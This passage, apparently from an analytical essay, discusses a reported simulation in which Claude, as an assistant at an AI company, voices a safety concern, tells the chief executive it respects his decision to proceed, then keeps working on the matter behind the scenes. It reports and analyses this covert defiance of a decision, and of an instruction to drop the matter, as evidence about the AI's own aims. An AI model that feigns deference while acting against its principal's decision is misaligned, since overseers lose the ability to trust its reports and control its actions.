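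The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulation in which the source of the aim is especially hard to identify. Claude, playing an assistant at an AI company, found conflicting results in a safety evaluation of a forthcoming model and raised the matter with the chief executive. He replied that he had reviewed the evidence and decided to go ahead. Claude said it respected his decision but kept working on the matter behind the scenes, so its concern outlasted an instruction to drop it, as the fifth test requires. However, its original instructions had told it to "do the right thing, even when it's hard", so it may have been choosing between two instructions instead of following its own ranking.
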